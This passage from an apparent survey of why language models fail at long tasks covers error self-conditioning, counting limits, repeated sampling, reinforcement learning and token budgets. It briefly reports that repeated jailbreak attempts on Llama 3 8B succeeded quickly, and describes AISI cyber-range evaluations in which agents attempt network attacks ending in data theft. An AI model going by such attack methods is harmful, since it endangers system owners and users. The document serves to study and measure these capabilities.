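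The models made more errors in later turns than in earlier ones. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with one that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. The researchers call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of errors. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt reduced the problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

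The rate of random slips here depended on what the context window contained and on whether the model reasoned before it answered, so it was not a fixed property of the network.

The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply while getting at least 80% of totals right. Without written steps, none of the models they tested this way got beyond six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be making about one error every 10,000 steps, and Gemini about one every 540.

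At Gemini's rate, a model would solve the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle 62% of the time, yet Gemini consistently failed it in the stepwise experiment. A Hanoi move is probably harder to get right than a lookup and an addition. The correct move depends on where all the disks are, whereas, as Sinha and colleagues point out, a model can add numbers in any order and in separate groups.

For newer models, Lee's room-swapping test is a closer comparison to Hanoi because the order of the swaps matters. The best models followed 1,000 swaps without error, about as many steps as a ten-disk Hanoi solution. A system described in a later section completed a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves by splitting the work among many short model calls. The collapse at eight disks therefore came from particular models in 2025 and how they used their tokens, not from a general limit of language models.

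### Counting identical letters

The second task, counting, is even simpler. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) showed models a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were. They tested 205 models without tools. Many of these can run with or without reasoning, so the study has 296 separate measurements.

Each measurement starts with one item and adds one at a time, with a single question at each length. The result is a list of right and wrong answers. Dai and Fan do not use the first wrong answer as the limit, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model was right again at some greater length. Instead, they look for the length that best divides the list into a part where the model is mostly right and a part where it is mostly wrong. Suppose the list has *n* answers, of which *c*₁ are right among the first *k* and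 *c*₂ are right among the rest. With *p*₁ = *c*₁/*k* and *p*₂ = *c*₂/(*n* − *k*), the quality of a cut after length *k* is its log-likelihood:

ℓ(*k*) = *c*₁ ln *p*₁ + (*k* − *c*₁) ln(1 − *p*₁) + *c*₂ ln *p*₂ + (*n* − *k* − *c*₂) ln(1 − *p*₂)

The best cut is the one with the highest value, provided that *p*₁ is above one half and *p*₂ is below it. Its value must also exceed the value for a single success rate across the whole list by more than ln *n*, so that a few stray errors don't produce a boundary. Suppose a model gets 48 of the first 50 lengths right and 3 of the next 50. A cut after 50 scores −19.7, while a single rate of 51% scores −69.3. The difference of about 50 exceeds ln 100, or about 4.6, so the cut counts as a boundary.

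Dai and Fan call this boundary the model's counting capacity. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023, based on only four measurements, to 56 for those released in 2026. Over the same period, the median context window grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. Some newer models did much worse than their predecessors. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 could count to about 620, but Opus 4.7 only to about 157.

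Random slips can't explain these counting failures. If a model with a capacity of 100 miscounted each item with the same small probability, it would get 80% of answers right at 32 items, 50% at 100 and 20% at 232. Instead, accuracy typically stayed close to 100% almost up to the boundary, then fell from 80% to 20% over a range about a tenth of the capacity, or about ten items for this model. On Tower of Hanoi, the change from 32 to 232 steps covers less than three disks, so a slow build-up of slips looks like a sudden drop when a graph shows accuracy by number of disks. Counting accuracy is measured by number of items, so the scale of the graph doesn't explain its sudden drop.

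Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a counting capacity of about 350, was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors past that length. When asked only for the last digit of the count, it was right 233 times out of 240, at lengths up to 479. These results don't look like those of a counter gradually losing precision. If the model had stored the whole count as one bfloat16 number, rounding would have damaged the last digit first. The model reasons before it answers, so it may have lost the hundred in its written reasoning.

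### Why written notes rarely help

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, keeping each model's weights the same. This is an added-resource test, with generated tokens as the resource. The median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens when it reasoned.

The gain from reasoning varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 could count to only 12 without reasoning but to at least 80 with reasoning and a larger token budget, so its limit of 12 was a resource limit. Sixteen models had run out of tokens at the original cap of about 8,000. Raising their cap to 32,000 increased the overall median gain only from zero to one item, though ten of the 16 still had no measurable upper limit. Other models may have reasoned very little. In a follow-up test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote almost no reasoning when it counted while doing an easy second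 task.

Dai and Fan's explanation is that a written count does not mark a position in a row of identical letters. A person counting a printed row can tick each letter with a pencil, but a language model cannot mark its input and can only add text after it. If it writes "40 so far", the note does not identify the forty-first "a", which looks like all the others. In a list of different words, a note such as "40 so far, up to *river*" would identify where to continue.

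Their control tasks support this. Three models followed chains of links between words, updated a running total from a list of numbers, and tracked the state of a simple machine as it read a series of words. These tasks require many steps, but the steps come with text that a model can refer to. Claude Sonnet 5, which could count only 89 identical letters, followed chains of about 300 links and kept correct running totals through 320 updates, the longest list tested.

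Dai and Fan classified 697 written reasoning traces in which models worked without such landmarks and gave a wrong answer. In 434 of them, the answer did not follow from the visible reasoning. In about a third of the 697, the model wrote out its own copy of the row or a numbered list, then reported where that list ended. Some lists stopped at a round number, and one ran to 1,000 before the model wrote that it still had to count the string. In another 140, the model kept rechecking its count until it ran out of tokens.

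Copying also fails when the row is long enough. Dai and Fan told two models to copy the row exactly, without counting it. One, with a counting capacity of 352, copied correctly up to 420 items and then began to leave out blocks of 50 to 200. The other had a counting capacity of only 89 but copied correctly up to 448, after which it repeated material. This is hard to reconcile with Dai and Fan's explanation, because a model that can copy 448 identical letters must be keeping its place somehow. If it could number each letter as it copied, it could also count to 448. The traces suggest that models lose their place when they try this, but the cause may be training or prompting. Apart from turning reasoning on and off, Dai and Fan changed the prompt only by putting long neutral text before the question, so they have not ruled out that some instruction would help.

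### The count inside the network

Dai and Fan also trained linear probes to read the count from the activations of six open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, at the last position of the prompt. For counts within a model's capacity, the probes worked best in the early layers, where their rounded output matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. By the last layer, the match rate was 20 to 50 percentage points lower.

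Past the boundary, no linear probe could read the exact count more than 11% of the time. But in five of the six models, the probe's estimate from the earliest layer still rose by about 0.3 to 0.5 for each extra item, while the estimate from the last layer fell. So some information about the size of the row survives in the early layers but does not reach the answer.

To test whether the models use this information, the researchers changed it. Altering the probe's reading at the last position had almost no effect on the answer. But in three models, shifting the count at all the item positions in the middle layers moved the answer in the same direction, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item the count was shifted. This effect almost disappeared past the boundary. In the other three models, shifting the count did not change the answer.

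Transplanting activations between rows gave clearer evidence that the models keep a running count. The researchers took the activations for the last eight to twelve items of one row, put them into a row of a different length, and then added more items. If the network keeps a running count in those activations, its answer should continue from the first row's count. The small model gpt-oss-20b gave that answer in 10 of 13 cases, and two other models did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18. These networks therefore carry a total forward from item to item, as a general counting rule would, although the mechanism works only over a limited range.

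### A missing rule or a lost place

By the added-resource test, the typical counting failure looks like an algorithm limit, since hundreds of times as many tokens did not extend the range. The effect of changing the symbols supports this. A rule that counted abstract items would work equally well for any symbol, but Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters and to 19 when section signs (§) did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 370 to 42. The number of tokens per item explains very little of these drops. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the row, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) and the symbols alone for 6%. A model that counts far with one symbol therefore usually counts far with others, but its exact limit still depends on how the row is written.

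Other results look more like a shortage of memory. Capacity rises with the total number of parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.69 among the 103 models whose size is public. Adding a second task lowered the count in two models, but each model was affected by only one kind of task, and in one model the effect was hard to distinguish from that of equally long text. If memory is the problem, it is memory inside the network, which an experimenter cannot enlarge without changing the weights, except by increasing numerical precision.

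Both descriptions may be partly right, because keeping a running total and keeping one's place are separate parts of the task. Claude Sonnet 5 can add numbers to a total hundreds of times when each number has its own line, so it has a rule for updating a total. It seems to lack a reliable way to find the next item in a uniform row. The addition networks in the previous section had a similar problem, and labels that helped them line up the digits made them accurate on much longer sums. The equivalent test for counting would put a different, unnumbered word after each letter and leave the question the same. If the model then counted much further with the same weights, its difficulty would be keeping its place.

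The theory does not rule out better counting at these lengths. Counting is in TC⁰, and the input gives a transformer information about each token's position, so different weights might well do better. The fall from about 620 to 157 between two successive versions of Claude Opus also suggests that training matters a lot, although Anthropic does not publish the models' sizes.

A model solving Tower of Hanoi can write down the position of every disk after each move, so it never has to keep its place in a row of identical items. Writing out these steps can let it solve longer puzzles, until it makes an error or habitually cuts its work short. A small improvement in per-step reliability adds hundreds of moves. The same improvement would help little with counting if the model still could not tell which letter came next.

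Dai and Fan suspect that long-running work also depends on a total that no single piece of text records. Counting capacity correlates with the length of software tasks that models can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, even after controlling for general ability (a partial correlation of 0.74). But the correlation rests on 24 models, and they found it by screening 66 benchmarks. They say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for such work, and an agent that works on files and code can usually refer to names and line numbers.

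## Repeated sampling

At the constant error rate estimated in the previous section, DeepSeek-R1 would solve the nine-disk Tower of Hanoi about once in 30 attempts. A hundred attempts with the same weights and the same token limit per attempt would very probably include a success. Extra attempts are a cruder resource than a longer chain of thought, because each attempt starts without the results of earlier ones.

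### The chance of at least one success

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, 100 attempts give it about a 0.01% chance, and it needs nearly 700,000 attempts for an even chance. An evaluator who allows only one attempt will usually see a failure in both cases.

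Extra attempts also let a model that makes random slips solve longer problems, but the gains come slowly. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.99, it has an even chance of completing a 69-step problem in one attempt. With 100 attempts, it has an even chance of completing a 495-step problem at least once, and with 10,000 attempts, a 953-step problem. Each further hundredfold increase in attempts adds about 460 steps.

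Evaluators have to estimate pass@k, because they don't know *p*. The usual method, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), collects *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the *c* correct ones:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. Suppose 2 of 200 attempts are correct. For *k* = 100, the fraction is (100 × 99) ÷ (200 × 199), or about 0.25, which makes pass@100 about 75%. Putting the observed rate of 1% into the first formula would give 63%. Either estimate may be wrong in a single experiment, but over many repetitions the method using the fraction is right on average, while the first formula gives an average that is too low. This happens because pass@k flattens as *p* rises, so overestimating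 *p* raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

### Why averages follow a power law

*Coverage* is the share of problems that at least one of *k* attempts solves, which is estimated by averaging pass@k over the problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured it with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On programming-contest problems, the coverage of the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. Coverage rose smoothly with *k* on most tasks, and its logarithm often followed a power law in *k*.

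Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this is odd, because on any one problem the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all attempts fail is about 1 in 38,000 for 100 attempts and about 1 in 1.4 billion for 200. Under a power law, each doubling of the attempts only divides the failure rate by the same factor.

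The explanation is that benchmarks mix problems with very different success rates. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure is

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ᵏ d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1),

which is a power law, although every problem in the mix follows an exponential. The easy problems soon stop contributing, and the remaining failures come from problems whose success rate is below roughly 1/*k*. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, failures shrink as *k*⁻ᵇ for large *k* exactly when the density of success rates near zero is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹. With *b* = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the failures.

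They also explained an exception, in which repeated attempts to *jailbreak* Llama 3 8B (get harmful output past its safety training) succeeded faster than any power law. The attackers broke through on every prompt within their budget, so the data had no tail of nearly impossible prompts.

Coverage can thus rise smoothly even if nothing changes from one attempt to the next. Extrapolating the curve is also risky, because a problem with no successes so far may have a success rate of one in a million or a rate too small ever to matter. If many problems have rates too small to matter, the curve will plateau. Brown and colleagues saw an extreme case in which none of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts per problem. They suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

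### Does training on checkable answers add abilities?

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes a reasoning model's attempts more likely to succeed, and often raises its single-attempt score a great deal. The model may have learned a new procedure, or it may more reliably use one that the *base model* (the model before this training) already had. If the base model solves the same problems when given more attempts, its earlier failures came from limited resources.

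In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B and for Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME 2024), with 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them at large *k*. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at *k* = 128.

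The gap grew with training in one of their own runs, which started from Qwen2.5-7B. These are its scores on problems outside the training set:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
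| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On AIME 2024, a trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems, all among the 23 its base model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model find its existing solutions more often but narrows the range of problems it can solve. But *distillation*, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised coverage at every *k* they tested. This fits the definition of an algorithm limit, since the stronger model supplies the procedure.

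The narrowing is less general than this conclusion suggests. When Yue and colleagues compared six training methods on the Omni-MATH test problems, the base model solved 69.1% within 256 attempts and the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7%, with three of the six slightly ahead of the base model. Their data better support the conclusion that training added very little at large *k*, at least for models of this size and training runs of this length. They left open whether much longer training would change the result.

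Training can raise accuracy on a single attempt while lowering coverage over many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A half the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 25.5% to 45%. With 1,000 attempts, the original model almost always solves both problems, while the trained one solves B less than 10% of the time, so coverage falls from nearly 100% to about 55%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses in real models to problems like B, which the base model rarely solves. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model where problems share strategies, once the strategies have specialised, every update that improves single-attempt accuracy makes some problem harder to solve.

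The developers of ProRL, a prolonged training run for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, argued that earlier runs were too short and too narrow for the model to discover anything new. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of ProRL's developers, retested the model in *The Invisible Leash* with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On a graph-colouring puzzle, the trained model was right 96% of the time on one attempt and its base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Across 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because a model with a success rate of 1/*n* on a question fails all *n* attempts 37% of the time. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and losses were more than three times as common.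 An earlier version kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle even with the most attempts tested, so longer training may have added some capability there.

### Lucky answers

A language model gives every token, and therefore every finite text, a nonzero probability. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, as it did in the tests by Yue and colleagues, the model would eventually write a correct solution to any problem whose solution fits in its output. A program that picks tokens at random would too, so success at large *k* is evidence about a model's procedure only to the extent that the model does better than random guessing.

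AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random is right 0.1% of the time, but it would solve 12% of the problems in 128 attempts, 64% in 1,024 and 99.97% in 8,192. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the base model solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 problems in 8,192 attempts and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%, so both did worse than random guessing would. With that many attempts, a model may do better just because its wrong answers vary more, and Wu and colleagues found that training had made the ProRL model's answers much less varied. The same doubt applies to Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solved 0.27% of the problems in the MATH benchmark in one attempt and 57% in 10,000 when Brown and colleagues checked only final answers.

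Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version of it. On final answers alone, the base model caught up as before. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. They argue that valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does, so rewarding right answers favours valid reasoning on average. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. A language model with eight billion parameters judged the reasoning, though the researchers ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts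 by hand. The base model might also catch up with more than 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They asked the base model for AIME answers without any reasoning, to estimate how often it could guess correctly, and removed the problems it sometimes got right this way. The crossover remained on the other 18. They also read the successful solutions to the hardest problems, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model rarely solved and for five of six problems from the filtered AIME set.

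Such judgements depend on how strict the reader is. One of the two solutions that Yue and colleagues give as examples of correct reasoning adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. The equation was sound, so the model had a suitable method, but a strict judge would reject the solution.

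Programs that must pass a set of tests are much harder to get right by luck, yet Yue and colleagues found the same crossover on three programming benchmarks. Lucky answers therefore explain part of the base models' success at large *k*, especially on AIME, but probably not all of it.

### When the base model has only the parts

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem the model never solves, because there is no successful attempt to reinforce. Training could still add something if the model can do each part of a task and occasionally combines them.

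Several experiments support this. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught models individual functions but not their combinations, which the models then learned through reinforcement learning. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a transformer that rewrites strings of symbols. In this setting, the researchers knew all its training data and could check every step. After reinforcement learning, the transformer solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even with far more attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 3, 5 and 7 make 26 as 3 × 7 + 5). The gains carried over to problems with more numbers and to forms of expression that were not in the training data. *OMEGA* (2025)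 reports a limit to such gains. Training raised accuracy on one type of geometry problem by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but accuracy on problems that required a new strategy mostly stayed near zero.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that these results and those of Yue and colleagues come from base models in different starting positions. To test this, Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they change 12345 to 23451 and then to 53451. The models learned both operations almost perfectly, but each problem required a sequence of two to four steps. Some models saw worked examples of such sequences before reinforcement learning began.

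| Model | Worked sequences seen | 1 attempt, before and after | 64 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | None | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |

On tasks the base model already did well, most of the gain from training was in single-attempt success, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On tasks where it succeeded only sometimes, training also raised coverage at 64 attempts. Qwen3 failed even though it knew both operations, and its failure was an algorithm limit that this training could not remove.

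Qu found in the training records that Gemma, which seems to have learned the task from nothing, had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of them just once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. In the test before training, Gemma made 9,600 attempts, 64 on each of 150 other problems. At that success rate, a test of this size would find no successes 64% of the time.

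### What zero successes rule out

If a model fails on all *n* attempts at a problem, its success rate is probably small, and the 95% confidence bound follows from asking which rate would produce so many failures only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln 0.05 ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Sixty-four failed attempts at one problem rule out only success rates above about 4.6%. For the Pythia models, 10,000 failures on each problem rule out rates above one in 3,300. A model with a success rate of one in a million would fail all 10,000 attempts at a problem 99% of the time.

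The bound applies only to the protocol that produced the failures, including its prompt, sampling settings, token limit and scoring method. Another of Qu's experiments shows how much the prompt can matter. Some models were trained on the adding operation only within longer sequences. They almost always failed when prompted to perform it alone, but sometimes performed it correctly as part of a complete solution.

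A model can also appear to fail a problem because the scoring is wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 127 of the 128 GSM8K problems that Brown and colleagues gave it. On the last one, none of its 10,000 attempts matched the official answer, which turned out to be wrong.

### Verifiers and voting

One correct solution among 10,000 attempts is useful only if it can be identified. Some tasks have a *verifier*, a program that recognises correct solutions, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. On these tasks, higher coverage directly means more solved problems. This is how DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, with 250 attempts per problem, beat the best single-attempt system of the time on SWE-bench Lite by 13 points.

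Without a verifier, a common method is to take the most frequent answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no other answer more than 20%, voting over many attempts will almost always be correct. If the right answer has 20% and some wrong answer 30%, voting does worse as attempts are added. Voting thus removes scattered slips but confirms a consistent mistake. (Voting on each step of a task, which a later section covers, works differently because a single step is much easier to get right.)

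Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling on MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As the number of attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt reached the right final answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Accuracy when selecting an answer by voting or with a *reward model*, a network trained to score answers, rose at most from 40.50% to 41.41%. These methods often failed to select the right answer even when the model had produced it.

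Real verifiers make mistakes too, and these matter most when correct attempts are rare. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is correct and the verifier accepts one wrong attempt in 1,000. About ten of every eleven accepted solutions will then be wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) extended the tests of HumanEval, a popular programming benchmark, about eightyfold. Measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3% for single attempts and by up to 28.9% for 100 attempts, as one would expect if more attempts give a model more chances to produce a wrong program that passes weak tests.

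Verifiers can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 programming-contest problems through the official tests, and for 35 of the problems, at least one solution failed. On SWE-bench Lite, the tests for 11.3% of the problems gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same solution. On such a problem, a model can fail with a correct program and then pass with the same program on a later attempt.

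## Longer runs and larger token budgets

A single longer run keeps its earlier results, unlike a series of separate attempts, so a model with enough tokens can test an idea, find that it fails and try something else. If an evaluator ends the run before then, the score is the same as if the model could not do the task.

### Answers that end too early

The clearest example of a resource limit is an answer that hits the token limit in mid-calculation. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested the open model Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and changed only the maximum number of tokens per answer.

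| Maximum tokens | Responses that hit the maximum | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

The weights, prompts and scoring stayed the same, so nearly all the failures at the small caps were resource limits. From 512 tokens upwards, almost every response was complete, so the plateau there is real and the remaining 7% of failures need some other explanation. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses were complete but 51.6% were correct, so the model must have given the correct answer in some responses before the cap cut them off.

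Truncation can also make a useful resource look harmful. When Verma turned on the model's reasoning mode and limited the total to 256 tokens, the reasoning used up all the tokens and accuracy was 8.4%. Anyone who compared the two modes at that cap would conclude that reasoning made the model worse at arithmetic.

### Agents with millions of tokens

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied much longer runs at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run on five benchmarks. They also used earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, which had budgets of 50 and 100 million tokens and a partly different set of models.

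These totals include input tokens. An agent rereads its context on every call, so an agent with 100,000 tokens in its context uses a million in ten calls, even if it writes very little. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns take about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn.

Runs of this length overflow the context window. Whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition it was told only that its answer had arrived, and in the other it was also told whether the answer was correct. A run ended when the token budget ran out or when a second model judged that three submissions in a row meant the same thing. In the condition with correctness feedback, a run also ended at the first fully correct answer.

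A run counts as a success from its first correct submission onwards, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. The main curves of success against tokens therefore can't fall, so they show what a model can reach with more tokens but not when further work makes an answer worse. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

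### Gains by benchmark

The table compares the usual published token budget for each benchmark with the largest one tested. The fourth column gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The last column gives the share of failed runs in the feedback condition that ended because they ran out of tokens.

| Benchmark | Budget, usual → largest | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase | Failed runs that ran out of tokens |
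|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M → 10M | 11.7 points | 12 | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5M | 11.9 | 6 | 8% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 | 9 | 39% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16M → 30M | 0.3 | 1 | 1% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 → 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5% |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve tasks. With ten runs on each, a gain of 11.7 points means about 14 of a model's 120 runs succeeded after the first million tokens. The gain also varied a lot between models.

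TerminalBench appears to gain little, but its budget grew by only about a third. Its score was still rising almost as fast per tenfold increase in tokens as FrontierMath's, and many of the failed runs had used up their tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly all the failed runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, so a still larger budget would have changed little. Software tasks can still need many tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The usual budget for SWE-Bench Pro already covers the range where performance rises steeply.

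HealthBench scores stayed flat although the token budget grew more than 600-fold. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may lack the medical knowledge, that the AI judge may be unable to detect further improvement, or that the scaffold may not suit the task. If the knowledge is missing, more tokens can't supply it, and these models had no tools for looking it up.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. From the first submission to the best one, success rose by 9 points without feedback and by 25 points with it, and it took a dozen submissions to get most of that gain. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions so that a model could not succeed by eliminating options. But a model that keeps proposing answers after twelve are marked wrong is still doing something close to repeated sampling with a verifier. The feedback doesn't show the model how to solve the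 problem, but it is an outside resource in addition to the tokens.

The same token budget can be split into ten shorter runs, counting the task as a success if at least one run succeeds. Splitting the largest budget this way raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, where success meant reaching at least the median score, it rose from 50% to 78%, so more runs still helped there even though longer runs had stopped helping. On the other three benchmarks the gain was 3 to 6 points. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, which suggests that the later parts of their long runs built on the earlier parts.

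### When a curve counts as flat

To decide whether a curve has reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] ÷ log₁₀ 2

Here *y* is the score in percentage points, and *g* is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a curve as flat if *g* is below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the second half of the budget added less than 0.3 points on a flat curve.

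With so few runs, a curve can easily cross this threshold. Each FrontierMath curve is an average over 60 runs, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and gives a slope of 5.5. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and 500 runs, two late successes are enough to cross it. The rule is therefore biased against classifying a curve as flat, and one lucky run can make a model appear to be still improving.

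A slope near zero also has more than one possible cause, as results from The Last Ones show. The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Its 32 steps run from scouting the network to stealing data from a protected database, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. No model finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. The oldest of the five models compared, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, both had flat curves by the end. Sonnet had completed few steps and made no further progress, while Mythos had completed most of them.

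The added-resource test gives a negative result for Sonnet. At least with this scaffold, Sonnet wasn't short of tokens, though it may have lacked a skill, a tool or the ability to work from its own summaries. Mythos had little room to improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the same version completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. A completed run has no steps left to gain, so only the unfinished runs could have raised the average. Readers can distinguish these two cases by looking at the height of the curve and the individual runs, but not from the slope alone.

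Software tests can produce the same effect. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 worked on two programming tasks at five levels of reasoning effort and scored the same at all five. The paper attributes this to the tasks, on which the model already earned full marks at the default level. The few failures that recurred at every level came from two faults in the program that checked the results.

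AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier study of seven models on two cyber ranges, found that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute, with no plateau. Whether a model appears to have reached its limit can therefore depend on how much compute the evaluator tests and how they define a plateau.

### What newer models do with a large budget

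Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest models, levelled off early, while later models mostly kept improving. A comparison at a small budget would have shown only part of the difference between older and newer models.

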